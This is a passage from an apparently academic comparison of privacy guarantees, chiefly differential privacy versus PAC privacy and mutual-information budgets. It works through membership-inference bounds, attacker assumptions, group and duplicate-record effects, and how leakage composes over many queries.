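The conversion from v to δ is too weak to give the very small δ that practitioners of differential privacy expect. At v = 0.111 it gives δ = 0.47. The best possible conversion gives 0.46, which is the exact δ for Ada's randomised report when ε is zero. For this formula to give δ = 0.00001, v would have to be 0.00000000005 nats. Cuff and Yu describe a finer conversion that allows a positive ε, but δ still cannot fall below a minimum set by v, however large ε is.

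The definition also lacks the group guarantee of differential privacy. In one of Cuff and Yu's examples, a procedure compares two people's numbers. If they are equal, it publishes the number with a small probability p, and if they differ, it says so with the same probability. Someone who knows one of the numbers learns at most p · 0.693 nats about the other, but someone who knows neither can learn an unlimited amount about the pair, because the shared number can be arbitrarily long.

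PAC privacy measures information under one stated prior and does not assume the attacker knows which other people are in the data, so it lacks both of Cuff and Yu's additions. However, its budget covers the whole secret at once, including every group of people.

### How often the worst can happen

A defender of mutual information can reply that large leaks are unlikely if the average is small enough. Zhu and colleagues note that their total budget B also limits the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacker's beliefs before and after all the answers. Because this divergence is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of it reaching some level t is at most B/t. The figures that follow are calculated from this inequality and do not appear in the paper.

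With a 50% prior, an output that fully reveals a person's membership produces a divergence of 0.693 nats. If the total budget is B nats, the chance of this happening to any one person chosen in advance is therefore at most B/0.693. A million answers at 2^−32 nats each use a total budget of 0.000233 nats, so the chance is at most 0.00034, or about one in 3,000.

This probability is small, but it is about 34 times a δ of 0.00001. Under differential privacy, the chance that the output reveals with certainty whether a person is in the dataset is at most δ, because any output that is impossible for one of two neighbouring datasets has probability at most δ for the other. The reveal-or-nothing release reaches the limit of B/0.693 exactly, so an owner who states only the total budget cannot guarantee a lower limit.

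The gap is wider for partial revelations. At the same budget, the chance that an attacker becomes at least 60% sure that a person is or isn't a member could be as high as 1.2%. Differential privacy with ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001 limits this chance to about 0.005%.

The total budget also limits how often many people could lose their privacy at once. In the 128-subset predictor, an attacker who identifies the secret subset learns everyone's membership. Identifying the subset would take a divergence of ln 128, or 4.85 nats, so the probability of it happening is at most 0.00005. If the owner instead flipped a separate coin for each person, the same budget would have to cover the information about all of them, and the expected number of people in the whole pool whose membership became certain would be at most 0.00034.

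The predictor is probably much safer than these limits suggest. Its noise is Gaussian wherever the models disagree, so any subset could have produced any noisy answer. Gaussian noise also tends to spread a leak evenly over many outputs. But the published guarantee gives only the total budget, and proving a smaller chance of exposure would require a separate analysis of the noise.

An owner can also lower the limit by choosing a smaller budget. At 2^−38 nats per answer, a million answers use 0.0000036 nats, and the chance of full exposure is at most 0.000005, half the usual δ. This should reduce accuracy very little, because contested answers are already close to random at such small budgets. The owner would have to set the budget with rare exposure in mind, since a budget chosen only for average attack success can leave the chance of exposure much higher than intended.

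### What a matched ε means

Papers on PAC privacy often translate their mutual-information budgets into values of ε, because more readers know what those mean. Zhu and colleagues do this by finding the ε that gives the same upper bound on the success rate of membership inference. They report that a total budget of about 0.11 nats matches ε = 1, and that a million answers at 2^−32 nats each match ε = 0.04, both with δ = 0.00001. For the million answers, both bounds are about 51.08%.

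The match therefore means that when a fair coin decides a person's membership, no attacker can be right more often than this on average. The paper's abstract calls it "the same guarantee", which is correct only for that number. The paper says elsewhere that the two notions differ in meaning, and that differential privacy gives the stronger guarantee because it does not depend on the input.

At ε = 1, the reveal-or-nothing release fits a budget of 0.111 nats and reveals a person's membership with certainty 16% of the time. A release with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 can do so at most 0.001% of the time, although both satisfy the same ceiling of 73.1%.

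The matched PAC guarantee is stricter in another respect, because it limits the total information released about all the records. Suppose an owner with 50,000 records published a separate randomised report about each one, with ε = 0.04. The whole release would satisfy differential privacy with that ε, because each record affects only its own report. Each report would carry about 0.0002 nats, so together they would carry about 10 nats, while the matched PAC budget allows a total of 0.000233 nats. An attacker interested in the whole training set, or in a large group, could therefore learn much more from this release than from one that met the PAC budget.

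An owner who sees a matched ε should therefore also ask for the total budget in nats. The owner can use it to calculate the ceiling for any attack with a known prior, and the chance of full exposure. The matched ε gives only the ceiling for membership attacks, and a reader may mistake it for a guarantee about every output.

### Measures in between

Several other definitions keep some of the averages and remove others. The most direct way to remove the average over outputs is to measure each output separately. Liu, Kawano and Cao (2025), in *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information*, use a measure called pointwise maximal leakage. For an output y and a secret X with possible values x, it is

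ℓ(X → y) = ln [ largest value, over all x, of P(x | y)/P(x) ]

The leakage ℓ is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any possible secret. A release is (ε, δ)-private in this sense if ℓ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Liu and colleagues prefer this measure to mutual information because an average barely reflects rare events, and to differential privacy because this measure accounts for what the attacker already knows.

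The prior affects the two measures in opposite ways. When Ada's chance of being in the data falls from 50% to 10%, the mutual information in her randomised report falls from 0.111 to 0.041 nats, but the pointwise leakage of the report "in" rises from 0.380 to 0.841 nats. The pointwise leakage rises because the report now raises her probability from 10% to 23%, a larger proportional increase than the earlier one from 50% to 73.1%. Mutual information falls because "in" is now a less common report and the attacker had less to learn on average.

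Gaussian noise cannot keep the pointwise leakage below a fixed limit for every output. For a single secret number drawn from a bell curve and published with Gaussian noise, a formula in Liu and colleagues' paper reduces to

ℓ = mutual information + z²/2

where z is the distance of the published value from its mean, in standard deviations. A value three standard deviations out adds 4.5 nats, however much noise the owner uses, since it makes some very improbable secrets much less improbable. The owner therefore needs a positive δ to allow for extreme outputs, as with Gaussian noise in differential privacy.

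Maximal leakage is an older measure that takes the average of the factor P(x | y)/P(x) over outputs before taking the logarithm. It still uses the largest factor for each output. For a secret with equally likely values, it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the attacker's best success rate after the release and the best rate before it. It therefore ranks the two releases about Ada in the same order as average attack success does, while pointwise leakage reverses the order:

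| Measure | Randomised report | Reveal or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Average attack success | 73.1% | 58% |
| Maximal leakage (nats) | 0.380 | 0.148 |
| Largest pointwise leakage (nats) | 0.380 | 0.693 |
| Chance that membership becomes certain | 0 | 16% |
| Differential privacy | ε = 1, δ = 0 | ε = 0, δ = 0.16 |

Residual-PAC privacy is still an average. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) measures the uncertainty an attacker has left after seeing the release, rather than the uncertainty the release removed. In the main version of the definition, the remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy of the secret, up to a known constant. For Ada's membership, it would be 0.693 − 0.111 = 0.582 nats for either release.

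The usual noise rule for PAC privacy leaves part of the privacy budget unused unless the noisy output is Gaussian. Zhang and Vorobeychik prove that the unused part equals the divergence between the output's true distribution and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Their method searches for the noise through a game in which one player chooses the least noise that meets the target and the other tries to infer the secret. The resulting noise uses the whole budget, which improves accuracy but removes the unintended safety margin that the usual rule left. The owner therefore has to choose the budget more carefully.

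Other definitions concern only membership. Izzo and colleagues start with a pool of records and train on a random half. An algorithm has membership inference privacy with parameter η if, for every record in the pool, no attacker can correctly guess whether it was in the training half with probability above 1/2 + η. They prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy implies this, with the same upper bound on the attacker's accuracy as in the ordinary membership game. The proof is not immediate, because the attacker has to distinguish all the halves that contain a record from all those that do not, rather than two neighbouring datasets.

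Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition permits rare outputs that reveal membership outright, and suggest that an owner may need to check an output before releasing it. They see the definition as suitable for uses less sensitive than health care and finance, such as recommending products or placing advertisements.

In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) also train on a random half of a pool, but they keep the limit on every output. Their definition, practical membership privacy, compares the probability of an output when a given person is in the training set with its probability when that person is not, averaging both over the random choice of the other records. With δ = 0, the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every person and every output.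 The reveal-or-nothing release would violate this limit.

These definitions differ in which averages they allow:

| Guarantee | Covers every output | Covers every person | Covers every dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy with δ = 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practical membership privacy with δ = 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Membership inference privacy | No | Yes | No |
| Mutual-information budget over a pool | No | Yes | No |
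| Average advantage in the usual membership game | No | No | No |

Averaging over the other records can make ε much smaller. Lowy and colleagues studied the exponential mechanism, a differentially private way of choosing one option from a list. For some pools, the ε in their definition was only a seventy-fifth of the ε in differential privacy. At that ratio, if a mechanism has an ordinary ε of 7.5, an attacker who knows all the other records can be right at most 99.9% of the time, while an attacker who knows only the pool can be right at most 52.5% of the time. The difference between the two values of ε was smaller for data with a wider spread, because outliers are easier to detect. Lowy and colleagues use their definition to explain why large values of ε often work in practice, and do not recommend it as a replacement for differential privacy.

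### Evidence that risk is uneven

Leakage averaged over people can be misleading because, as Feldman argued, models tend to memorise rare records. An attacker then succeeds mostly on those records, which contribute little to the average.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues argued that an attack should count as successful if it can identify even a few members with very few false accusations. Because of their work, researchers now often report an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members) of 0.1% or less. An attack that identifies 1% of members and accuses almost nobody else has an average success rate of only about 50.5%, but the people it identifies have lost their privacy.

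In 2024 Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr applied a similar argument to defences without a mathematical guarantee. They tested five such defences with stronger attacks on the most vulnerable records, and found that the original evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Carefully tuned DP-SGD did better than all five, even with an ε too large for its formal guarantee to mean much. This supports differential privacy as a method, since clipping and noise protected the most vulnerable records better than defences designed to look good on average, but it does not show that a large ε gives a meaningful guarantee.

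The low false-positive standard also separates guarantees that look identical on average. Take the three guarantees that give a ceiling of 51.08%, and suppose an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The following limits are a calculation from the definitions, for a pool in which half the people are members:

| Guarantee | Members identified, at most | Accusations that are right, at most |
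|---|---|---|
| Average success of at most 51.08% | 2.26% | 96% |
| Mutual information of at most 0.000233 nats | 0.29% | 74% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.00001 | 0.11% | 51% |

A mutual-information budget is much stricter here than a limit on the attacker's average success alone, because confident answers use up the budget quickly. Differential privacy is stricter still. It keeps the attacker's accusations close to guesswork at this false-positive rate, while the mutual-information budget allows them to be correct roughly three times in four for a small number of people.

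Jebreel and colleagues, who judged the published attacks to be weak threats, base that view in their 2026 review on five conditions that an attack has to meet:

1. Membership could reveal something sensitive. In particular, the training data must cover a whole population, the people who match what the attacker knows must not have different values for the sensitive attribute, and the attacker's assumed knowledge must be plausible.
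2. The target model does not overfit badly, with a gap of at most 10 percentage points between training and test accuracy.
3. The model is accurate enough for someone to deploy it, with test accuracy within 5% of the best available.
4. The attack identifies some members with almost no false positives, and at least 95% of its accusations are right when only 10% of candidates are members.
5. The attack costs less than training the target model.

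None of the widely cited attacks on classifiers that they examined met all five. They warn that owners who use such attacks to measure risk may give up accuracy for protection they do not need. They also cite a study in which a leading attack by Carlini and colleagues lost most of its power once the researchers limited overfitting, set the attack's thresholds realistically and assumed that few candidates were members. The records the attack marked as vulnerable also changed from one training run to the next, which makes it harder for an attacker to know which membership claims to trust. However, a person exposed by one released model does not benefit from being safe in another.

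The fourth condition makes it possible to compare this standard with the formal guarantees. If 10% of candidates are members, accusations can be right 95% of the time only if the true-positive rate is at least 171 times the false-positive rate. Differential privacy with δ = 0 keeps that ratio below e^ε, so any ε below 5.1 rules out such an attack. The values of 7 or more that Lowy and colleagues report in industry are too large to rule it out. A mutual-information budget does not limit the ratio, because an attack may have no false positives, but it does limit the share of members that such an attack can identify. At 0.000233 nats, that share is at most 0.07%.

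The review is persuasive about typical records in well-trained models, but its conditions are too strict for some model owners. It acknowledges that certain records remain vulnerable even in models that do not overfit, and that membership alone can violate someone's privacy if the training data come from an addiction clinic or a mental health study. In those cases, an attacker does not need the data to cover a whole population. Most of the experiments it reviews use public collections of non-sensitive images or text, so the results are little evidence of how much damage an identification would do. The owner of a model trained on clinic records has reason to limit rare but confident identifications, even if known attacks seldom succeed against the average patient.

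## What the attacker is assumed not to know

A guarantee that averages over possible secrets gives no protection against an attacker who already knows the secret. Differential privacy hardly depends on the attacker's ignorance, because the attacker may know every record but one. Barber and Duchi (2014), in *Privacy and Statistical Risk*, show why this caution makes sense with the example of a study of genes and disease. The list of participants is public, and an attacker knows the disease status of all but a few of them. The study should not reveal the status of those few. Barber and Duchi add that rigorous definitions of privacy against weaker attackers have been hard to find, and that many attempts had fatal flaws.

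But few real attackers know that much. Damien Desfontaines remarks in *Why not differential privacy?* that the only realistic way to know everyone else's data is to have access to the database, which leaves little to protect. Researchers have therefore tried to make use of what attackers do not know.

### Relying on natural uncertainty

If Facebook published the exact average income of its users, it would violate differential privacy, because the figure contains no noise. But Bassily, Groce and colleagues (2013) argue in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* that this would not seriously harm anyone's privacy, since an attacker would need implausibly precise knowledge of millions of other incomes to work out one person's.

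An earlier definition, noiseless privacy, formalises this idea. The owner states a probability distribution for the dataset, given what the attacker knows. A release is private if its output has nearly the same distribution whatever value one person's record takes. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records replaces the noise that the owner would otherwise add.

Bassily and colleagues show that a release can satisfy noiseless privacy against a well-informed attacker but violate it against one who knows less. Suppose every record lies close to a common value, which is either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the owner publishes that value. The answer is almost certainly −1 if Alice's record is near −1, and +1 if it is near +1, so the release violates noiseless privacy. Yet the owner would have published the same answer without Alice's record, as in the example of smoking and cancer.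 If the attacker already knows the common value, the release satisfies the definition.

Coupled-worlds privacy avoids both problems by comparing the real output with one a simulator produces without Alice's record. The two outputs must have nearly the same distribution, in the (ε, δ) sense, for every data distribution in a class the owner specifies. If the class includes all distributions, the definition is equivalent to differential privacy. A smaller class can allow exact answers. A guarantee that holds against one attacker also holds against anyone who knows less.

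Bassily and colleagues proved that some exact statistics meet this definition. If the records are independent and spread over a bounded range, an owner can publish their exact sum, with a δ that shrinks exponentially as the number of records unknown to the attacker grows. An owner can also publish an exact table of counts for a random sample, after replacing small counts with zero, provided the attacker is unsure of the sample's size. If the attacker knows the size, the owner can create that uncertainty by discarding a random number of records. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, their formula gives an average of about 115 discarded records, regardless of the sample's size.

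These results do not extend to trained neural networks. Xiao and Devadas object that such proofs exist for only a few computations, under very specific assumptions about the data. Desfontaines worries more about the assumptions themselves, because an owner has to model what every possible attacker knows, and even a slight misjudgement can void the guarantee.

### Assumptions about nature and about the attacker

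Statisticians routinely assume that their data follow some distribution. In *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, Steinke and Ullman (2020) argue that this assumption is quite different in a privacy definition, where it is about the attacker rather than about nature, the process that generates the data.

For example, an employer may learn that two employees have expensive medical conditions. This does not identify anyone as long as the employer knows nothing else. But the healthy employees may later mention that they are healthy, or the employer may find out that only one employee had such a condition before a certain person joined. If the assumption about the employer's knowledge turns out to be wrong, nobody can undo the leak.

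A model of the data can also be good enough for statistics and still fail to protect privacy. Suppose one centre rounds its measurements to whole numbers and another records two decimal places. An analyst who treats all the values as draws from a bell curve will still estimate the average well. But the digits of the exact average may reveal that someone went to the second centre, which could be sensitive.

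Outliers cause a more serious failure, because noise scaled to the typical effect of one person's data may not hide them. If n values come from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, replacing one of them typically changes their average by about σ/n, but the change can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an owner wants to publish the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19, and expects their wealth to have a standard deviation of about $500,000. The typical change is then $5,000, so the owner adds noise of roughly that size. If the published average is over a billion dollars, readers can guess that Jeff Bezos tested positive.

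Steinke and Ullman recommend using such assumptions to predict accuracy, not to guarantee privacy. The owner could cap each person's wealth at $10 million before averaging, and add enough noise to hide any value up to the cap. If the owner is right about the employees, the cap doesn't change the average. If not, the average is wrong but Bezos is still protected. This requires more noise, because one person can now change the average by up to $100,000 instead of the typical $5,000.

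### A query built from one person's features

Privacy can fail even when the data fit the model exactly. In another example from Steinke and Ullman, each of n people has d features and a secret label, and all of these are independent fair coin flips with values +1 or −1. Write x_ij for feature j of person i and y_i for that person's label. An analyst chooses weights w_j and asks for

q = Σ_i y_i · (Σ_j w_j · x_ij)

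This roughly measures how well a linear rule with those weights predicts the labels, so an analyst might naturally ask for it. If the analyst chose weights of +1 or −1 without knowing the data, replacing one person typically changes q by about √d.

Now suppose the analyst is an attacker who knows Alice's features and uses them as the weights. Each weight times Alice's matching feature is then 1, so she contributes +d or −d to the total, depending on her label. For everyone else, the products are random signs that mostly cancel out, and their combined contribution has a standard deviation of about √(nd).

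With 100 people and 10,000 features, Alice contributes +10,000 or −10,000, while the standard deviation of everyone else's contribution is about 1,000, so the sign of the answer reveals her label. Noise scaled to the typical change, which is 100, would not hide it. Differential privacy requires noise scaled to the largest change one record can cause, which is 20,000 here. At ε = 1, that noise limits the attacker's success rate to at most 73.1%.

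The attacker does not need all of Alice's features. The features of a relative who shares 75% of them would be enough, because the weights would still give Alice a contribution of 5,000 in one direction or the other. With more general queries, the number of features needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of people. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so they can come close to singling out one person in a million.

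Anyone who knows a patient's symptoms can submit them to a prediction service, so the service can receive queries similar to that patient's record. An owner who assumes that queries are unrelated to particular records is therefore making an assumption about the service's users.

### Uncertainty the owner creates

Steinke and Ullman's argument applies to PAC privacy if the prior models the population, but not in the same way when the owner creates the uncertainty by training on a random part of a pool of data.

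In the 128-subset predictor of Zhu and colleagues, the procedure sets the prior at 50%, so outside information such as a voter register or a relative's genome cannot change it. In differential privacy, too, the owner creates the uncertainty, by adding noise.

The owner can also choose the prior by choosing how many subsets each record goes in. Zhu and colleagues note that putting each record in fewer subsets makes it harder for an attacker to name any record the owner used. If each record were in 32 of the 128 subsets, a blind guess that a given person's record was used would be right 25% of the time instead of 50%, but a guess that it was not used would be right 75% of the time.

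Random sampling also changes the outcome of Steinke and Ullman's two examples. The figures below are calculated from the PAC noise rule, with a budget of 2^−8 nats for one answer. In one example, the owner publishes the average wealth of a random half of 200 employees, one of whom is worth $150 billion. The average is at least $1.5 billion if that person is in the half, and far smaller if not. The rule therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of about $8.5 billion, which hides whether the owner used that person's record.

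Suppose the owner answers the query built from Alice's features using a sample that includes each of the 100 people with probability 1/2. Including Alice changes the answer by 10,000, and the rule adds noise with a standard deviation of about 57,000. An attacker who guesses her label from the sign of the answer is right only about 53.5% of the time. The owner does not have to foresee the attack, because the noise depends on how much the actual answer varies across samples of the actual pool. However, PAC privacy does not guarantee this protection for her label, because the secret it covers is which people the owner used, and it assumes that the attacker already knows their records.

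An attacker may also know something about the secret sample before sending any query. Xiao and Devadas show that the central inequality still holds if both the attacker's prior success rate and the mutual information account for this knowledge. If the owner flipped a separate coin for each person, knowing whether the owner used other people's records would leave Alice's prior at 50%. With only 128 subsets, that knowledge can change her prior. The secret contains 7 bits however large the pool is, and each person whose membership the attacker knows roughly halves the number of possible subsets.

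Ten such people are usually enough. On average, only 0.11 of the 127 wrong subsets would match what the attacker knows about all ten, so there is at least an 88% chance that only the right one remains. The attacker would then know everyone's membership before the service answered any queries. The usual attacker in differential privacy, who knows about everyone except Alice, would already know about her too.

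Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker learns about the secret subset only from the model's answers. The owner has to keep that assumption true for as long as the service runs. For example, the owner could not tell people on request whether the model was trained on their records, because ten people who compared their replies could probably identify the subset.

### Who is in the pool

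The 128-subset design is not meant to hide whose records are in the pool. For a model trained on an addiction clinic's records, a person's presence in the pool may be the most sensitive fact.

Suppose Alice has an unusual combination of symptoms and her record is labelled "ill", but every model trained without her record predicts "healthy" for those symptoms. An attacker who knows this submits her symptoms to the service, which has a budget of 2^−32 nats per answer.

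- If Alice is not in the pool, all 128 models answer "healthy". The owner adds no noise, so the service always answers "healthy".
- If Alice is in the pool, 64 models have trained on her record. If they have memorised it, they answer "ill" and the other 64 answer "healthy". The noise then makes the released answer practically a coin toss.

A single answer of "ill" therefore proves that Alice is in the pool and reveals her diagnosis. If she is in the pool, ten such queries produce at least one "ill" 99.9% of the time.

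The PAC guarantee still holds. The probability of "ill" is about 50.001% if the secret subset contains Alice's record and 49.999% if it does not, so the answer reveals almost nothing about which subset the owner picked. Differential privacy would compare the pool with and without Alice's record. Removing her record from the pool lowers the probability of "ill" from 50% to zero, so even one answer would need a δ of at least 0.5.

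This example follows from the definition and the noise rule, and is not a published attack. It requires an attacker who knows how the models would answer without Alice's record. It also requires her record to change some model's answer, which is most likely for rare records that models tend to memorise. But the record does not have to change all 64 models. The table gives the probability that the service answers "ill":

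| Budget in nats | Alice not in the pool | One model answers "ill" | 64 models answer "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−4 | 0% | 3% | 50% |
| 2^−8 | 0% | 31% | 50% |
| 2^−32 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

When only one model has memorised Alice's record, a smaller budget hides the secret subset better but makes her presence in the pool easier to detect. A few random answers would not hide her presence. If the service gave a random label 2% of the time, it would answer "ill" 1% of the time without Alice and about 50% of the time with her.

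With differentially private voting, an answer of "ill" in the same case is only weak evidence that Alice is in the data. In the earlier example of 27 models with ε = 1, the service gives that answer about once in 730,000 queries without her record, and about once in 268,000 if her record changes one model's vote. The answer is therefore at most 2.72 times as likely with her record as without it.

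PAC privacy for databases can expose the pool in a similar way. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that computes totals for 64 random halves of a customer table and releases a noisy version of one of them. The system returns an empty result with a probability equal to the share of halves that contain no customer matching the query. If only Alice matches, it returns a number half the time. If nobody matches, the result is always empty, so any number shows that a matching customer exists.

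An owner could reduce the harm by choosing a pool in which membership reveals little, such as all the patients of a general hospital instead of those of one clinic. But an unexpected prediction of "ill" could still reveal Alice's diagnosis, because PAC privacy with a known pool does not treat the contents of the records as secret.

### Copies and relatives

Duplicate records weaken both kinds of guarantee. Suppose Alice has 14 nearly identical rows in the pool and the owner samples rows separately. The chance that the secret subset contains at least one of them is 99.99%, so an attacker can be almost certain that the owner used her data.

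The duplicates can also remove the noise. There is a 99.2% chance that all 128 subsets contain at least one of Alice's rows. If they do, and one row is enough for a model to memorise her diagnosis, all 128 models will give the same answer, and the service will release it exactly without using any of its budget.

Under differential privacy, Alice's 14 rows count as a group. If ε is 0.04 for each row, it is 0.56 for all 14, so an attacker can be right about her presence at most 63.6% of the time. The limit for a single row is 51%, so the guarantee for the group is weaker, but it still covers whether she is in the data at all.

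The solution under PAC privacy is to sample people instead of rows. Battiston and colleagues ask the owner to name a "privacy unit", such as a customer. The system includes or leaves out all of a customer's orders, and the items in them, together. Every customer has a 50% prior probability of being included, however many orders they have placed, and the budget does not change. A customer with many orders makes the totals vary more, so the system automatically adds more noise. To get the same protection from differential privacy, the owner has to limit how much one customer can contribute or prove a sensitivity bound that covers all of a customer's rows.

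Sampling by person does not account for relatives. If Alice has an identical twin in the pool, the twin's record contains most of what an attacker might want to know about Alice's genes. Differential privacy limits the combined influence of the two records to 2ε, so the answers cannot reveal much that depends on those records alone. PAC privacy limits only what the answers reveal about whether the owner used each twin's record.

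Coupled-worlds privacy can treat such cases explicitly, because the simulator can be denied more data than the record the owner wants to protect. Bassily and colleagues give the example of a school that wants its students to be no worse off than if the whole school had stayed out of a study. The definition then protects each student's record by comparing the real output with one computed without any of the school's records. An owner could protect members of a family in the same way, though proving that a trained model meets the requirement would be a separate problem.

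### Inference about groups

PAC privacy's main advantage with related people is that its guarantee does not weaken as the group grows. Suppose the secret subset always includes either all eight members of a family or none of them. After a million answers at 2^−32 nats each, an attacker can guess correctly whether the family is in the subset at most 51.08% of the time, the same as for one person. The matching differential-privacy guarantee has ε = 0.04 for one person and 0.32 for eight, which allows a success rate of up to 57.9%. For a group of 100, ε is 4 and the limit is 98.2%, even before allowing for the increase in δ.

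This comparison favours PAC privacy, but the two limits concern different facts. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about whether the family is in the data. PAC privacy assumes the attacker knows the family is in the pool, and limits only what the attacker can learn about whether the owner picked a subset that contains them.

The tighter limit that Zhu and colleagues claim for groups applies to an attacker who has to be right about every member. As the group grows, the prior chance of being right about all of them falls from 1/2 towards 1/128. For a prior of 1/128, the limit on success after the same million answers is 0.98%.

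However, the answers can improve the attacker's chances by about 25% relative to blind guessing when the prior is 1/128, compared with about 2% when it is 1/2. The result also depends on what the attacker wants to know about the group. If the owner samples the eight relatives separately, an attacker can guess that the owner used at least one of their records and be right about 99.6% of the time without seeing any answers.

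The small number of subsets also limits how much protection a large group can gain. If the owner flipped a separate coin for each person, a blind guess about 20 people would have about a one in a million chance of being completely right. With 128 subsets, an attacker who picks one at random has at least a 1 in 128 chance of being right about all 20, and picking the correct subset also reveals the membership of everyone else in the pool.

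## How leakage adds up over many queries

An attacker might ask a prediction service the same question thousands of times, or use earlier answers to search for inputs where one patient's record affects the prediction. If the service's owner expects millions of queries, they therefore need a way to add up leakage that stays valid whatever users ask.

### Composition under differential privacy

If a service gives k answers and each is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, then all k together are kε-differentially private. This rule is called basic composition. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves it for answers with independent noise. The probability of a series of such answers is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one record multiplies each probability by at most e^ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(kε).

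Basic composition also covers adaptive queries, because the limit on each factor holds even for a query that an attacker chose after reading the earlier answers. *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2021) notes that when δ is positive, the values of δ also add up.

With δ = 0, no better general rule is possible. In Steinke's example, Laplace noise is added to each of k counts, and one person's presence in the data raises every count by 1. Some outputs are e^(kε) times as likely with that person as without. But they occur only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2^−k, or about one in a million for 20 counts.

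A small δ allows the owner to disregard such rare outputs. The logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities with and without the record is called its privacy loss. The losses of separate answers add up, but some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel. The result is advanced composition, under which the total grows roughly as the square root of k. *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023) gives the formula for k answers that each have parameters ε₀ and δ₀:

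ε = ε₀ · [√(2k ln(1/δ₁)) + k(e^(ε₀) − 1)], with a total δ of kδ₀ + δ₁

The owner chooses δ₁. For 10,000 answers with ε₀ = 0.01 and δ₁ = 0.00001, basic composition gives a total ε of 100 and advanced composition gives 5.8.

Gaussian noise allows an exact calculation. The privacy loss of one answer then follows a bell curve with mean ρ = S²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ, where S is the sensitivity and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The sum of k such losses is again a bell curve, with mean R = kρ and variance 2R. Steinke shows that the smallest valid δ for a given ε is

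δ = Φ((R − ε)/√(2R)) − e^ε · Φ(−(R + ε)/√(2R))

where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, R can be at most about 0.036. If the owner divides this among a million answers, σ must be about 3,730 times the sensitivity. Laplace noise under basic composition would need a scale of a million times the sensitivity.

### Why information budgets can fail to add

The chain rule for mutual information, used earlier for records, also applies to answers. For a secret S and two answers R₁ and R₂, it is

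I(S; R₁, R₂) = I(S; R₁) + I(S; R₂ | R₁)

The last term is what the second answer reveals to someone who has already seen the first, which can be more than the second answer reveals on its own. Suppose the owner publishes the result of a fair coin flip, "in" or "out", and later publishes whether it matched Ada's true membership. Neither release reveals anything about Ada by itself, but together they reveal whether she is a member.

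Adding fresh noise to every answer prevents this if the queries are fixed in advance. Cuff and Yu prove that budgets add when the answers are independent given the data. Xiao and Devadas prove the same for PAC privacy, and find that T identical computations need at most √T times as much noise to stay within the budget for one.

Adaptive queries can break the rule even with fresh noise. The owner calculates the noise for each answer from how much the output varies across the possible secrets, and that variation depends on how likely each secret is. At the start, all 128 subsets are equally likely. Suppose earlier answers leave an attacker with two candidates, subsets 17 and 40, each with probability 1/2. The attacker trains the models for all 128 subsets and finds an input that only model 17 classifies as "ill".

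Under the original prior, the secret model has a 1 in 128 chance of predicting "ill", so the prediction's variance is small and the owner adds correspondingly little noise. For this attacker the chance is 1 in 2, so the variance is about 32 times as large. At a small budget of b nats, the attacker therefore learns about 32b nats from the answer.

Until 2026, an owner with a persistent secret had to choose between two unattractive ways of dealing with this. Zhu and colleagues describe a theorem from a 2024 doctoral thesis by H. Xiao that sets two limits for each answer. The answer may reveal at most b nats under the original prior and at most b′ nats under any prior whatever. If the total so far is at most B, the next answer adds at most

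the smaller of b′ and b + b′ · √(2B)

The square root accounts for how far the attacker's beliefs may have moved. If the owner sets b′ about equal to b, the total grows linearly with the number of answers, but the noise has to hide every difference between outputs, however unlikely, much as in differential privacy. If b′ is much larger than b, the bound on the total grows with the square of the number of answers, at least while the total is small enough to be useful.

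The second choice is less bad than "quadratic" suggests when there are only 128 subsets. In a service with two classes, noise that meets the budget b under the original prior keeps b′ below about 32b, since the most extreme case is one subset giving a different prediction from the other 127. For a million answers at 2^−32 nats each, the old theorem then gives a total of at most 0.00036 nats, compared with 0.00023 if budgets simply added. The difference matters more with more answers. The old bound would reach 0.111 nats, the total that matches ε = 1, after about 51 million answers, while simple addition would reach it after 477 million. b′ could also be far larger for a secret with many more possible values.

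### Tracking the attacker's beliefs

Zhu and colleagues restored simple addition by having the owner recalculate the noise from what an ideal attacker would believe at that moment. The owner keeps a list of 128 probabilities, one for each subset, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set every probability to 1/128 and draw the secret subset.
2. When a query arrives, compute how much the models' outputs vary, weighting each model by its subset's current probability. Choose the noise so that someone with exactly these beliefs would learn at most b nats.
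3. Add the noise to the secret model's output and release the winning class.
4. Multiply each subset's probability by the likelihood of the noisy output if that subset were the secret one. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and use them for the next query.

If r is the noisy output, M(s) the output of the model for subset s and Σ the covariance matrix of the noise, the update in step 4 is

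new P(s) ∝ P(s) · exp(−½ (r − M(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − M(s)))

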